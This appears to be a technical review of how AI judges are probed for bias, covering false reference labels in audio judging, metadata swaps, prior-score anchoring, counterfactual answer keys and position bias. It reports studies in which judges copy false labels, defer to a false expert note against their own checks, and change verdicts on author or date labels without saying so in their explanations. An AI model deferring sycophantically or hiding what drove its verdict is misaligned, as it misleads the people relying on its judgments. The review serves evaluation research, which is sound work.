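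GPT-Audio repeated the false label on 99% of clips when it was in the rubric, but on 45% when it came after the question. Every other judge's rate also varied with placement by at least 20 points. Placement also changes which judge looks worst. Of the six, GPT-Audio followed the label most often when it came before the question, but only fourth most often when it came after. An evaluator who tests one placement therefore learns little about the others, and should at least test the one the deployed prompt uses.

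A judge with a low reference-follow rate may be checking labels against the recording or ignoring them altogether, and the matched condition, where the label is correct, helps to tell which. Audio-Flamingo-3 improved from 0.68 to 0.83 with correct labels and never repeated more than 41% of the false ones, so it seems to have used labels selectively. Voxtral repeated few labels of either kind, but it was not a good judge, since it identified the emotion in only 17% of clips without a label. GPT-Audio was right on 98% of clips with a correct label and repeated 95% of false labels placed before the question, so it hardly distinguished between correct and false labels.

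Oddly, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking gave the correct label on only 25% of clips in the matched condition but repeated false labels on up to 57%. The audit reports one matched figure per attribute, not one per placement, so the 25% may come from a placement where labels have little effect on this judge. An evaluator repeating the sweep should run the matched condition at all four placements and subtract the reference-follow rate from the matched accuracy at each. The difference will be close to zero for a judge that copies every label, and large for one that accepts correct labels and rejects false ones.

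### Authority or position?

GPT-Audio and both Qwen judges followed the wrong label most when it was in the rubric, and Gemini-3-Flash followed it most when it was in the system instruction. Park and colleagues attribute this pattern to authoritative framing. The person who sets up the task normally gives instructions in both places.

However, the results only partly support authority as the main cause, which should lead a judge to follow labels readily in both the system instruction and the rubric. Gemini-3-Flash followed the label least in the rubric, and both Qwen judges followed it least in the system instruction. GPT-Audio followed the label at an average rate of 0.93 in the two authoritative placements and 0.70 in the other two, and Gemini-3-Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction (0.72 and 0.66). For the Qwen judges and Audio-Flamingo-3, the two averages were within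 two percentage points of each other. Audio-Flamingo-3 and Voxtral followed the label most when it came after the question, which carries no special authority.

The sweep also can't separate the effect of authority from the effects of other differences between placements. For example, a hint in a rubric may differ from a plain reference label in wording and in distance from the point where the judge answers.

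Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the effects of position and channel for one text model, Qwen3.5-27B. The test used 300 multiple-choice questions that the model almost never got wrong without a note. Ni inserted a note naming a wrong option, such as "Note from the session organiser: The answer is B", at one of three points: the end of the system message, the top of the user's message, or between the options and the instruction to answer. The first two points differ only in channel, since both come before the question, and the last two differ only in their position within the user's message.

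The model's error rate was 10.9% with the note in the system message and 21.7% with the note after the options. Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user's message changed the rate by only about 3 points, so most of the apparent effect of the system message came from the note's position in the prompt. Adding a false argument for the wrong option reversed the pattern. The error rate was then 67.2% when the note and argument came before the question and 40.4% when they came after the options.

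The authority conveyed by the note's wording also mattered. With the position fixed, attributing the bare note to the organiser or a named professor instead of another participant added about 10 points to the error rate, and stating the answer firmly instead of tentatively added 16. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, also kept the wrong answer fixed and varied only how the prompt described its source. In all five open-weight text models they tested this way, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest correct answers and a "verified source" changed the most. The verified source had no such effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the effect also depends on the model.

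Billa provides some evidence that the wording of a warning affects how often audio models follow a false transcript. When told to ignore the transcript completely, Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed it in 7.9% of trials, compared with 19% under the standard warning. Calling the transcript deliberately corrupted lowered the rate further, so a description of the source's reliability had more effect than a direct order.

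A reference label is a bare claim, so Ni's results suggest that it should do more harm after the question than before it. Four of the six audio judges fit this pattern on emotion, and Audio-Flamingo-3 fits it strongly on language, where its rate rose from 0.07 before the question to 0.60 after it. GPT-Audio did the opposite on emotion, where its rate fell from 0.95 to 0.45. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar inconsistency when it moved the same block of rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance improved for two models, got worse for two, and didn't clearly change for the fifth. A developer therefore can't rely on a general rule or another model's results to choose a safe placement.

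Comparisons that change several things at once can also mislead. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Audio-Flamingo-3 lost 10% to 34% of its correct answers, depending on the question set, when the user suggested a wrong answer after the model had answered. It lost 36% to 73% when the original instruction presupposed the wrong answer, for instance by asking the model to analyse audio "about" it. This seems to contradict the audit, where the same model followed later labels more, but having already answered can make a model less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. When Ni showed Qwen3.5-27B its own correct solution before a wrong note, the note's effect fell by 22 points on questions that were harder for the model.

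An evaluator can separate the effects of position and authority by first putting the same sentence at each position. The evaluator can then keep the sentence in one place and change only the attribution, for example from "the reference label" to "another listener's guess". If authority is responsible, changing the attribution should affect the judge's answers. In an audio prompt, the evaluator should also record whether the label comes before or after the clip, since moving the label relative to the question may change this.

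### What counts as chance?

The audit's correction for chance is too large for any judge that is ever right without a label. Suppose that a judge ignores the label, is right with probability *a*, and spreads its errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers. It will then give the particular wrong answer named in the prompt with probability

b = (1 − a) / (K − 1)

This equals the audit's value, 1/(K−1), only if *a* is 0, meaning the judge is always wrong. Even a judge that guesses at random is right 1/K of the time, so it matches the false label 1/K of the time. The audit's correction gets further from the right value as the judge gets more accurate.

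The error matters most for language, which most of the judges identified almost perfectly from the recording. The table shows results for the rubric placement. The last column replaces 1/(K−1) in the audit's formula with *b*, which gives (RF − b)/(1 − b). This is the share of clips on which the judge copies the label, assuming it otherwise answers as it would have without a label.

| Judge | Accuracy, no label | Expected rate if it ignores the label (b) | Observed RF, rubric | Audit's normalised RF | RF normalised with b |
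|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.36 | 0.213 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

GPT-Audio also followed false language labels above chance, although Park and colleagues conclude that only Audio-Flamingo-3 did. At one placement, it followed them on 27% of clips, or about 65 of a possible 240, when its own errors would have produced fewer than one match. Its rates at the other three placements, 0.10 to 0.12, are also far above the 0.003 expected from its errors. The normalised score is zero in all these cases. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's rate of 0.18 with the label in the rubric is also a real effect, because its own errors would not produce that many matches. Of the five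 judges in the table, only Gemini-3-Flash resisted the label completely.

The corrected figure for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking is less trustworthy. The model's accuracy was 0.36 without a label and 1.00 with a correct one. Outside the rubric, it repeated only 9% to 15% of false labels, less than the 21% expected if it had ignored them. Something other than poor hearing probably lowered its unaided accuracy, which would make *b* too high. The table omits Voxtral because only 10% of its language outputs were usable. Most of those usable answers may have been the false label, even though its reference-follow rates were only 0.04 to 0.11. Evaluators should therefore also report the rate among usable outputs.

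Setting negative values to zero also hides whether a model avoids the false label, which an evaluator would want to know. Voxtral may have avoided the label on emotion, where it gave that label on 4% to 5% of clips at two placements, compared with the roughly 12% implied by its accuracy of 0.17.

The formula for *b* is only an approximation, because errors are rarely spread evenly. A judge that often misclassifies sad speech as calm will seem to follow the label whenever the false label for a sad clip is "calm". It is better to measure *b* by running the same clips through the same prompt without the label sentence and counting how often the judge gives the answer that will later serve as the false label. Subtracting this rate from the rate with the false label present gives the effect of the label, whatever kinds of errors the judge makes.

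Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a control of this kind to study how eleven models respond to a user's pushback. They replayed each conversation with the pushback deleted and subtracted the resulting rate of changed answers from the rate with pushback. On the hardest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without any pushback. Without the subtraction, those changes would have counted as giving in. They also found that an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on moral questions where a model's own answers were nearly evenly split than on questions it always answered the same way. An evaluator could separate uncertain clips from clear ones in the same way by running the unlabelled prompt several times per clip.

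Adding any text to a prompt can change the answer, so a third run with an irrelevant sentence at the same placement would show how much of a false label's effect comes from the added text alone. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared audio models' answers without text to their answers with a misleading or an irrelevant description. On emotional speech, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell from 41.8% without text to 27.8% with an irrelevant description and 0.0% with a misleading one.

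### The same label can have different effects on different attributes

A false label might push a judge equally hard on emotion and language but change far fewer of its language answers, because the judge starts out more confident about language. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test this by measuring how much a hint changes the log-odds of the suggested answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. Three small text models answered multiple-choice questions hundreds of times each, with and without a line attributing an answer to a professor, a friend or a dog. The average change in log-odds was roughly constant across answers whose probability without the hint ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The change was larger for the professor than for the friend or the dog, which had nearly the same effect.

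If audio judges behave similarly, a label that raises the log-odds of a false answer by 3 would increase its probability from 0.10 to 0.69 if the judge sometimes gave that answer anyway, but only from 0.003 to 0.06 if it almost never did. A judge could then appear vulnerable on emotion and safe on language even though the label had the same effect on the log-odds in both. Neither the raw reference-follow rate nor the corrected one can rule this out. Measuring log-odds requires many repeated runs per clip, because you can't estimate a probability from a single answer, and the estimate is imprecise when the judge almost never gives the false answer. Log-odds are more useful for comparing placements or attributes than for deciding whether a judge is safe to use, which depends on how many verdicts change.

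### A specialist label against a reference label

Park and colleagues also compared the reference label with the specialist label, the classifier output that several judges copied in the wrong-label controls. They kept the emotional recordings unchanged and supplied a false specialist label, a false reference label, or both. The table shows how often each judge gave the false answer. The "none" column is supposed to show this rate when neither label was supplied.

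| Judge | Reference label | Specialist label | Both | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Every judge followed the specialist label more often than the reference label. The difference was small for GPT-Audio and large for Audio-Flamingo-3, which followed the specialist label on 52% of clips and the reference label on 16%. Park and colleagues conclude that the specialist label is the stronger shortcut.

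The "none" column appears to show accuracy instead. Audio-Flamingo-3 identified the emotion correctly in 68% of clips from the recording alone, so it could not also have given a particular wrong answer in 70% of them. For five of the six judges, the column's figure is within 0.06 of their accuracy without a label. The column therefore can't serve as the unlabelled baseline. Subtracting it would make it look as if false labels led Audio-Flamingo-3 to give false answers less often.

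The reference column is identical to the "before the question" column of the placement sweep for every judge except Voxtral, so the comparison seems to use that placement. At each judge's most effective placement, the reference label came much closer to the specialist label: 0.85 against 0.86 for Gemini-3-Flash, 0.99 against 1.00 for GPT-Audio, and 0.97 against 1.00 for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct. For these three judges, the specialist label's advantage depends mostly on where the reference label was placed. A clear gap remains for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking (0.57 against 0.91) and a smaller one for Audio-Flamingo-3 (0.41 against 0.52).

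Voxtral's reference rate is 0.41 here, but in the placement sweep it is 0.05 when the label comes before the question and no higher than 0.25 at any placement. Park and colleagues don't explain the difference. Voxtral's apparent resistance to reference labels on emotion is doubtful until someone reruns the test.

Supplying both labels tests whether two false labels mislead a judge more than one does. It can't show which label has more influence, because both name the same wrong emotion. For most judges the second label added little, partly because the specialist label alone was already near the maximum. But Audio-Flamingo-3 rose from 0.52 to 0.68, more than the 0.60 expected if each label had misled it independently. It may have treated the matching labels as confirmation of each other.

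To compare the two labels directly, an evaluator could give them different wrong answers. For a sad recording, the specialist label could be "angry" and the reference label "happy", and the evaluator would count how often the judge answers "angry", "happy", "sad" or something else. Swapping "angry" and "happy" between the labels on a second run would keep a judge's preference for one emotion from deciding the result. The evaluator should also repeat the test with the labels' positions swapped, since the placement sweep shows that moving a label can matter as much as changing its source.

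## False labels and references in text judging

Prompts for text judges often include information besides the text to be judged, such as the answer's author, a score from an earlier judge, or a reference answer to grade against. An evaluator can falsify any of these and check whether the verdict changes, much as with wrong reference labels given alongside audio. The results are harder to score because some text judges are supposed to follow what the prompt supplies.

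### Metadata swaps

A metadata swap exchanges the labels describing two answers while keeping the answers fixed. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) adds invented labels after the answers, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and a matching sentence dating the other to 1950. The judge is asked which answer is better, then asked again with the labels exchanged. A judge that relies on the answers' text should choose the same answer both times.

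The study tested six judges on 100 pairs from each of two datasets: ELI5, which contains Reddit users' explanations of factual questions, and LitBench, which contains short stories. Besides dates, the labels gave the source of the text (expert, human, language model or unknown) and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The study reports a verdict shift rate, meant to show how often swapping labels changes the verdict, and a cue acknowledgment rate, the share of the judge's explanations that mention the label.

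With date labels, GPT-4o shifted by 30 points toward the "new" answer on ELI5, and Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on LitBench. Neither mentioned the date in any explanation. The table gives the LitBench results, with shifts in percentage points and mentions in percent.

| Judge | Shift toward "2025" | Date mentioned | Shift toward "educated" | Education mentioned | Shift toward "human" over "LLM" |
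|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 | 25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 | 11 |

A judge has some reason to prefer the newer answer on ELI5, because a 1950 explanation of a scientific question could be out of date. That reason doesn't apply to stories, where the judge has the whole text and the date doesn't indicate how good the writing is.

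The acknowledgment rate is less informative than the shift. The prompt asked for the choice before a brief reason, so judges that followed that order had already chosen when they wrote the explanation. The rate also covers every explanation, including those for verdicts that the labels didn't change. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, although that label shifted its verdicts by only −3 points. It mentioned the date in 57%, with a shift of 32 points. A mention is therefore weak evidence that a label changed the verdict. The speech judges preferred louder clips but wrote about "prosody", so a missing mention isn't evidence that a label had no effect. An evaluator would learn more by calculating the rate only for pairs where the verdict flipped.

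### Flips that cancel

Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the difference in how often the judge chose the first answer under the two label arrangements. Several of the values for gender and ethnicity are negative, which is impossible for a proportion.

The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose that a judge compares ten pairs, first with answer 1 labelled "new" and then with answer 2 labelled "new":

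| Pairs | Choice when answer 1 is "new" | Choice when answer 2 is "new" | What the judge followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Answer 1 | Answer 1 | Text (or slot) |
| 2 | Answer 2 | Answer 2 | Text (or slot) |
| 2 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | "New" |
| 2 | Answer 2 | Answer 1 | "Old" |

The verdict flips on four pairs out of ten. But the judge chooses answer 1 six times under each arrangement, so the difference in selection rates is zero. In general, if a share *u* of verdicts follow one label and a share *v* follow the other,

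share of verdicts that flip = u + v

difference in selection rates = u − v

The difference in selection rates gives only the minimum share of verdicts that flipped when the labels changed. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the rates behind GPT-4o's 30-point difference. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled "new" and in 42 when it was labelled "old". At least 30 verdicts must have flipped, but as many as 86 could have, with 58 following the "new" label and 28 following the "old" label.

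This matters most for the labels that seemed harmless. The gender shifts ranged from −6 to +4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels. But a judge that favored female authors for some stories and male authors for others could produce the same figures even if the labels changed many of its verdicts. Other work suggests that label effects do vary in this way. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) told judges that a text was their own or another's, and found that the direction of the shift depended on what they were rating. It reversed when they rated the feasibility of research proposals. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) put the label in the filename. Judges had a small persistent preference for human authors over language models, but context-specific effects were often larger, and their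 variability made the preference harder to detect.

The share of flips has a weakness too, because it includes the random changes that occur whenever a prompt is repeated. These changes mostly cancel in the difference. An evaluator should report *u* and *v* separately, along with the share of verdicts that flip when the same prompt runs twice with no swap.

A run without labels is also useful because swapping labels can't by itself show whether they change how strongly the judge prefers an answer's position. On the ELI5 pairs in *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o chose the first answer 57% of the time on average across the two arrangements of dates, but 43% across the two arrangements of "human" and "LLM". If the labels had only shifted verdicts toward the favored label, the averages should have been similar, so the labels may also have changed the judge's position preference.

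### Newer judges

These judges were already old when the study appeared in February 2026, so the sizes of their shifts are weak evidence about current models. Later results are mixed. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested whether authorship labels affect judgments of arguments with and without logical fallacies. The models' judgments stayed stable across the labels, while people's shifted more. Labels may affect these judgments less than they affect a choice between two stories, because a judge can check for a fallacy by reading the argument.

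Being able to check the answer isn't always enough, however. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. These judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judged an item three times, and the majority decision counted as its verdict. It then judged the item three more times with an added note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

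The false note overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the agent because the expert had failed it. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

In 67% to 75% of these errors by the two Claude judges, as in the database example, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. The percentages are approximate because a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7, sorted the errors into types. But if most of the errors are of this type, giving the judge more evidence won't prevent them.

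Brown and colleagues also found that the Claude judges gave in more often on runs where they took more steps, and concluded that the judges that investigate most are the most affected. The correlations are weak, at 0.21 and 0.23, and item difficulty could explain them. A judge probably takes more steps when the evidence is ambiguous, and a false note may also have more influence in those cases.

### Prior scores

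Judge prompts often include earlier verdicts even when no one intends to influence the judge. In an automated revision loop, one model writes a text, a judge scores it, and the first model tries again until the score is high enough. The old score can remain in the prompt when the judge assesses the new version.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, scored from 0 to 5, with 4.0 needed for acceptance. It used three versions of the prompt: one with no history, one that described the text as a revision, and one that also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4.0 and carried no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

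With the full history in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same texts 0.71 points lower on average than with no history, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, two of them by less than 0.1 points.

"Anchoring" usually means that an estimate moves toward a number someone has just seen, so a prior score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a prior score of 3.9. GPT-4.1 behaved this way on one summary, where its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. On a piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the prior score's value made almost no difference. In that case, the judge may have reacted to being told that an earlier version had failed.

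The design can't show whether the judge is anchoring on the prior score, because the prompts with a prior score also contained an attempt number. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest a matched prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. Including high prior scores would also help, because a random 4.9 should raise the rating of a mediocre text if the judge is anchoring.

They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 gave the classifier's wrong label for 81.5% of those messages when the prompt included that label, and for 65.8% when it didn't. Most of the apparent copying was therefore GPT-4.1's own error, and including the label added about 16 percentage points. It also cut the share of messages that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly from 21.6% to 11.3%.

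Kapetanovic and colleagues assigned false labels to the other 219 messages, which the classifier had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these right with no label in the prompt, and it switched to the false label on 17 of those 167 (10.2%).

Some deference to the classifier was reasonable here, since it was right on 49.7% of the messages. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 messages in the first group and 167 in the second, or 48.8% of the total. The probe therefore shows that the judge's verdict isn't independent of the labels, but it doesn't show that changing the verdict was irrational.

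### The invalid-label placebo

An irrelevant sentence controls for the effect of adding text to a prompt, but not for the effect of text that looks like an answer. Hu and Qu (2026) used a placebo to measure the second effect. Their paper, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, studies conformity, in which a model abandons a correct answer to match what others say. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, not on judging tasks.

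Each model answered a question, then answered it again with six lines added to the prompt asserting a wrong option, such as "The answer is B". In the placebo version, the six lines named an option that didn't exist, such as "E" on a question with options A to D. The table shows how often models changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Text added before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
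|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming a nonexistent option | 15.2% |
| Six lines naming a wrong option, no source | 66.5% |
| The same wrong option from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong option from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The placebo did no more damage than neutral text of similar length, so most of the changes require a real option for the model to switch to, not just a repeated answer-shaped phrase. Attributing the wrong answer to experts made it more persuasive, but most of the effect occurred without any source. A metadata swap can't detect this effect because its labels describe the candidates without indicating which is better.

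Hu and Qu's placebo test could not detect a model repeating the nonexistent option "E", because they read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the valid letters. Their result shows that the placebo rarely made models switch from a correct answer, but not whether models would have repeated "E" if they could. An evaluator who reuses the placebo should read the judge's written output and count those repetitions separately. For a judge of emotion, the placebo might be "The reference emotion is Tuesday", and for a pairwise judge, "The better answer is C".

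Another of their results suggests that the inserted lines had some effect besides persuasion. When all six lines gave the correct answer, models that had already chosen it still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time, more often than with the placebo. The inserted answer was correct, so following it can't explain those switches. The placebo may therefore not reproduce all the disruption that a plausible label causes, which is another reason to run the matched condition.

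### When the judge should follow the reference

In reference-based grading, the judge is supposed to mark an answer against a key supplied in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow the key when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

They replaced the correct key for each question with a different answer, then graded two candidate answers, one matching the original key and one matching the replacement. For a question about a goalkeeper, the original might be Gianluigi Buffon and the replacement Jens Lehmann. The table shows the verdicts that the key requires and the verdicts of two hypothetical judges that don't follow it properly.

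| Key | Candidate's answer | Verdict required by the key | Judge that uses only its own knowledge | Judge that requires the answer to match both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

All three columns agree when the key is correct, so ordinary test data can't distinguish these judges. With the replaced key, the judge that uses only its own knowledge has an accuracy of 0%, and the judge that requires a match with both the key and its own knowledge has an accuracy of 50%.

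On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original keys to 49.8% with random replacements of the same type. Across judges, accuracy fell most when the candidate matched the replacement key, which suggests that GPT-4o mostly behaved like the judge in the last column. Llama 3.3 70B fell to 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the key. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is much smaller in at least one newer model.

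Lee and colleagues trace the failures to the judges' own knowledge. When the replacement key matched what the judge already believed, accuracy barely fell. It fell more when the replacement was a famous person, and when the question concerned a fact that doesn't change over time. Stronger instructions to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

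Whether this is a fault depends on what the judge is for. Lee and colleagues argue that a grader should follow the key because facts change after a model's training and some datasets use deliberately counterfactual answers. That argument is convincing for a question about who holds an office, but a random replacement for a settled scientific fact looks like a mistake in the key, and many developers would want to know about it. A judge could grade against the key and report the suspected error in a separate field.

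A judge fails the audio probes when it repeats a false reference label, but it fails Lee and colleagues' test when it doesn't follow a false key. A judge that always defers to the prompt would fail the first test and pass the second, and one that always trusts its own evidence would do the reverse. The evaluator therefore has to specify in the task which source has authority before scoring the probe. The instructions "Mark the answer against the key, even if you think the key is wrong" and "Decide whether the answer is true; the key may contain errors" require opposite verdicts in the last two rows of the table. An evaluator can run the same items under both instructions, and a judge that gives the same verdicts each time is ignoring the change in instructions.

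Sometimes neither source should have full authority, as when a human reviewer's note is usually but not always right. A single verdict can't show whether the judge used such a note well, so the evaluator has to compare how the judge responds to true and false notes. Brown and colleagues' data allow this comparison because their note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 changed 30% of its wrong verdicts and 18% of its right ones, so it followed true notes somewhat more readily than false ones. Adding a warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced these figures to 12% and 5%, which prevented most of the harm from false notes but also more than half of the corrections from true ones.

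## Order-swapped positive controls for pairwise judges

The order of the two answers can decide a pairwise judge's verdict, even when the prompt contains no false label or key. The usual test is to run each comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same MT-Bench question. GPT-4 kept its verdict on 65% of the pairs and chose whichever answer came first on 30%. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 12 judges and more than 100,000 comparisons. According to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026), that study showed that position bias is a stable property of each model and varies with the quality gap between the candidates.

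That gap makes the swap test hard to interpret. Two answers by the same model are often about equally good, so when a judge has to pick one, very little may be enough to change its choice.

### Slot preference or near tie?

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, separate the two explanations with a simple model. Let θ be how strongly the judge prefers candidate X to candidate Y on their content, and let β be how strongly it is drawn to the first slot (negative if it is drawn to the second). Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that it chooses X are

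2θ + 2β when X comes first

2θ − 2β when X comes second

With only one order, the evaluator learns the sum θ + β and can't separate the candidate's quality from the slot's effect. With both orders, adding the two lines gives θ and subtracting them gives β. This requires the judge's probabilities, however, and most judges return only a letter. If a judge always gives its likelier answer, the chosen candidate changes with the order whenever |β| > |θ|. A changed verdict can therefore come from a strong bias toward one slot or from a weak preference between the candidates.

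*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a judge's consistency between orders depends on the closeness of the candidates. Its test set, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability, and in the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict was inconsistent between the two orders.

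| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The judges were the same in both columns, so most of the increase probably comes from smaller differences between the answers. An evaluator would measure three times as much inconsistency in GPT-5-Chat on the hard pairs as on the easy pairs. According to the paper's abstract, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the paper's table supports this only for Gemini. The row for people isn't directly comparable with the others because different people judged the two orders, so disagreements between them count as inconsistency.

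Feng and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in the judge's output also contributes to these rates, but it seems to have been the smaller part for at least one judge. Over ten runs of Qwen3-4B, the variance of the inconsistency rate was 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. If each of the 9,750 pairs had come out consistent or inconsistent by chance in each run, the variance would have been at least five times larger, so mostly the same pairs must have been inconsistent each time. The evidence is weaker for a larger Qwen model, whose variance was three times as high.

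An order-swapped positive control avoids near ties by using pairs with a known, easy right answer, such as clean speech against the same kind of speech in heavy noise. The evaluator presents each pair in both orders. A judge that can detect the difference should have a large θ on such a pair, so a verdict that still changes with the order indicates a strong position bias. If the judge can't detect the difference, θ is near zero however easy the pair is for people, and the verdict can change without a strong bias. Identical clips are the opposite control. They make θ exactly zero, so the judge's choice shows which slot it defaults to.

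### Two rates and a third derived from them

Park and colleagues built their pairwise test around two rates. The position-lock rate, L, is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same slot in both orders:

L = P(slot chosen in first order = slot chosen in second order)

The gold-aligned rate, g, covers all trials in both orders:

g = P(chosen slot holds the better candidate)

Neither g nor L is enough by itself. A judge that always answers "A" and one that tosses a coin both have g = 0.5, but L is 1 for the first and about 0.5 for the second. L doesn't show whether a judge's consistent choices were any good.

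The two rates together determine a third one, which the audit doesn't report. Consider the two trials that make up a pair. If the judge picks the same slot twice, the better candidate is in that slot exactly once, so the judge is right on one trial of the two. If it picks the same candidate twice, it is right on both trials or on neither. Let q be the share of these order-consistent choices that are right. Then

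g = L/2 + (1 − L)·q

q = (g − L/2) / (1 − L)

The formula assumes a forced choice between A and B, and it shows how tightly slot preference limits accuracy. With L = 0.8, g must be between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the judge hears.

Three results from the July 2026 audit show what q adds. In all three, the clips were concatenated with a short tone between them. The pair counts are reconstructed from the published rates, assuming every output was usable.

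On naturalness, Gemini-3-Flash had L = 0.42 and g = 0.69, so it was right on only 69% of trials even though the clips in each pair were at least one point apart on a five-point scale. Across both orders of the 60 pairs, it chose the same slot on 25, the better clip on 29 and the worse clip on 6. Choosing the same slot therefore caused more of its errors than preferring the worse clip did. When it chose the same clip in both orders, it was mostly right, with q = (0.69 − 0.21)/0.58, or about 0.83.

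The six consistent errors also limit how much of L could be guesswork. A judge that guesses at random in both orders will choose the same slot twice half the time, the better clip twice a quarter of the time, and the worse clip twice a quarter of the time. Six consistent errors would therefore imply about 24 guessed pairs, of which about 12 would fall in the same-slot group. Guessing can explain roughly half of the 25 pairs in that group, and the rest suggest a real bias toward a slot.

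Qwen3-Omni-Instruct had L = 0.38 and g = 0.26 when it compared clean clips with noisy ones, so q is about 0.11. It chose the noisy clip in both orders on 22 of the 40 pairs and the clean clip in both orders on 3. Its choice moved with the noisy clip when the order was swapped, so a slot preference doesn't explain those 22 pairs. A test that measured only consistency would have counted them in the judge's favor. The judge may have misread the question, or it may actually rate noisy speech higher. An evaluator could check by asking which clip is noisier. If the judge picks the noisy clip, it can detect the noise, and the fault is in how it interprets "better" or "cleaner".

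Qwen3-Omni-Thinking had L = 1.00 and g = 0.50. It made no order-consistent choices, so the numerator and denominator of q are both zero and q is undefined. The judge may have detected the noise but still chosen by slot, or it may not have detected the noise at all.

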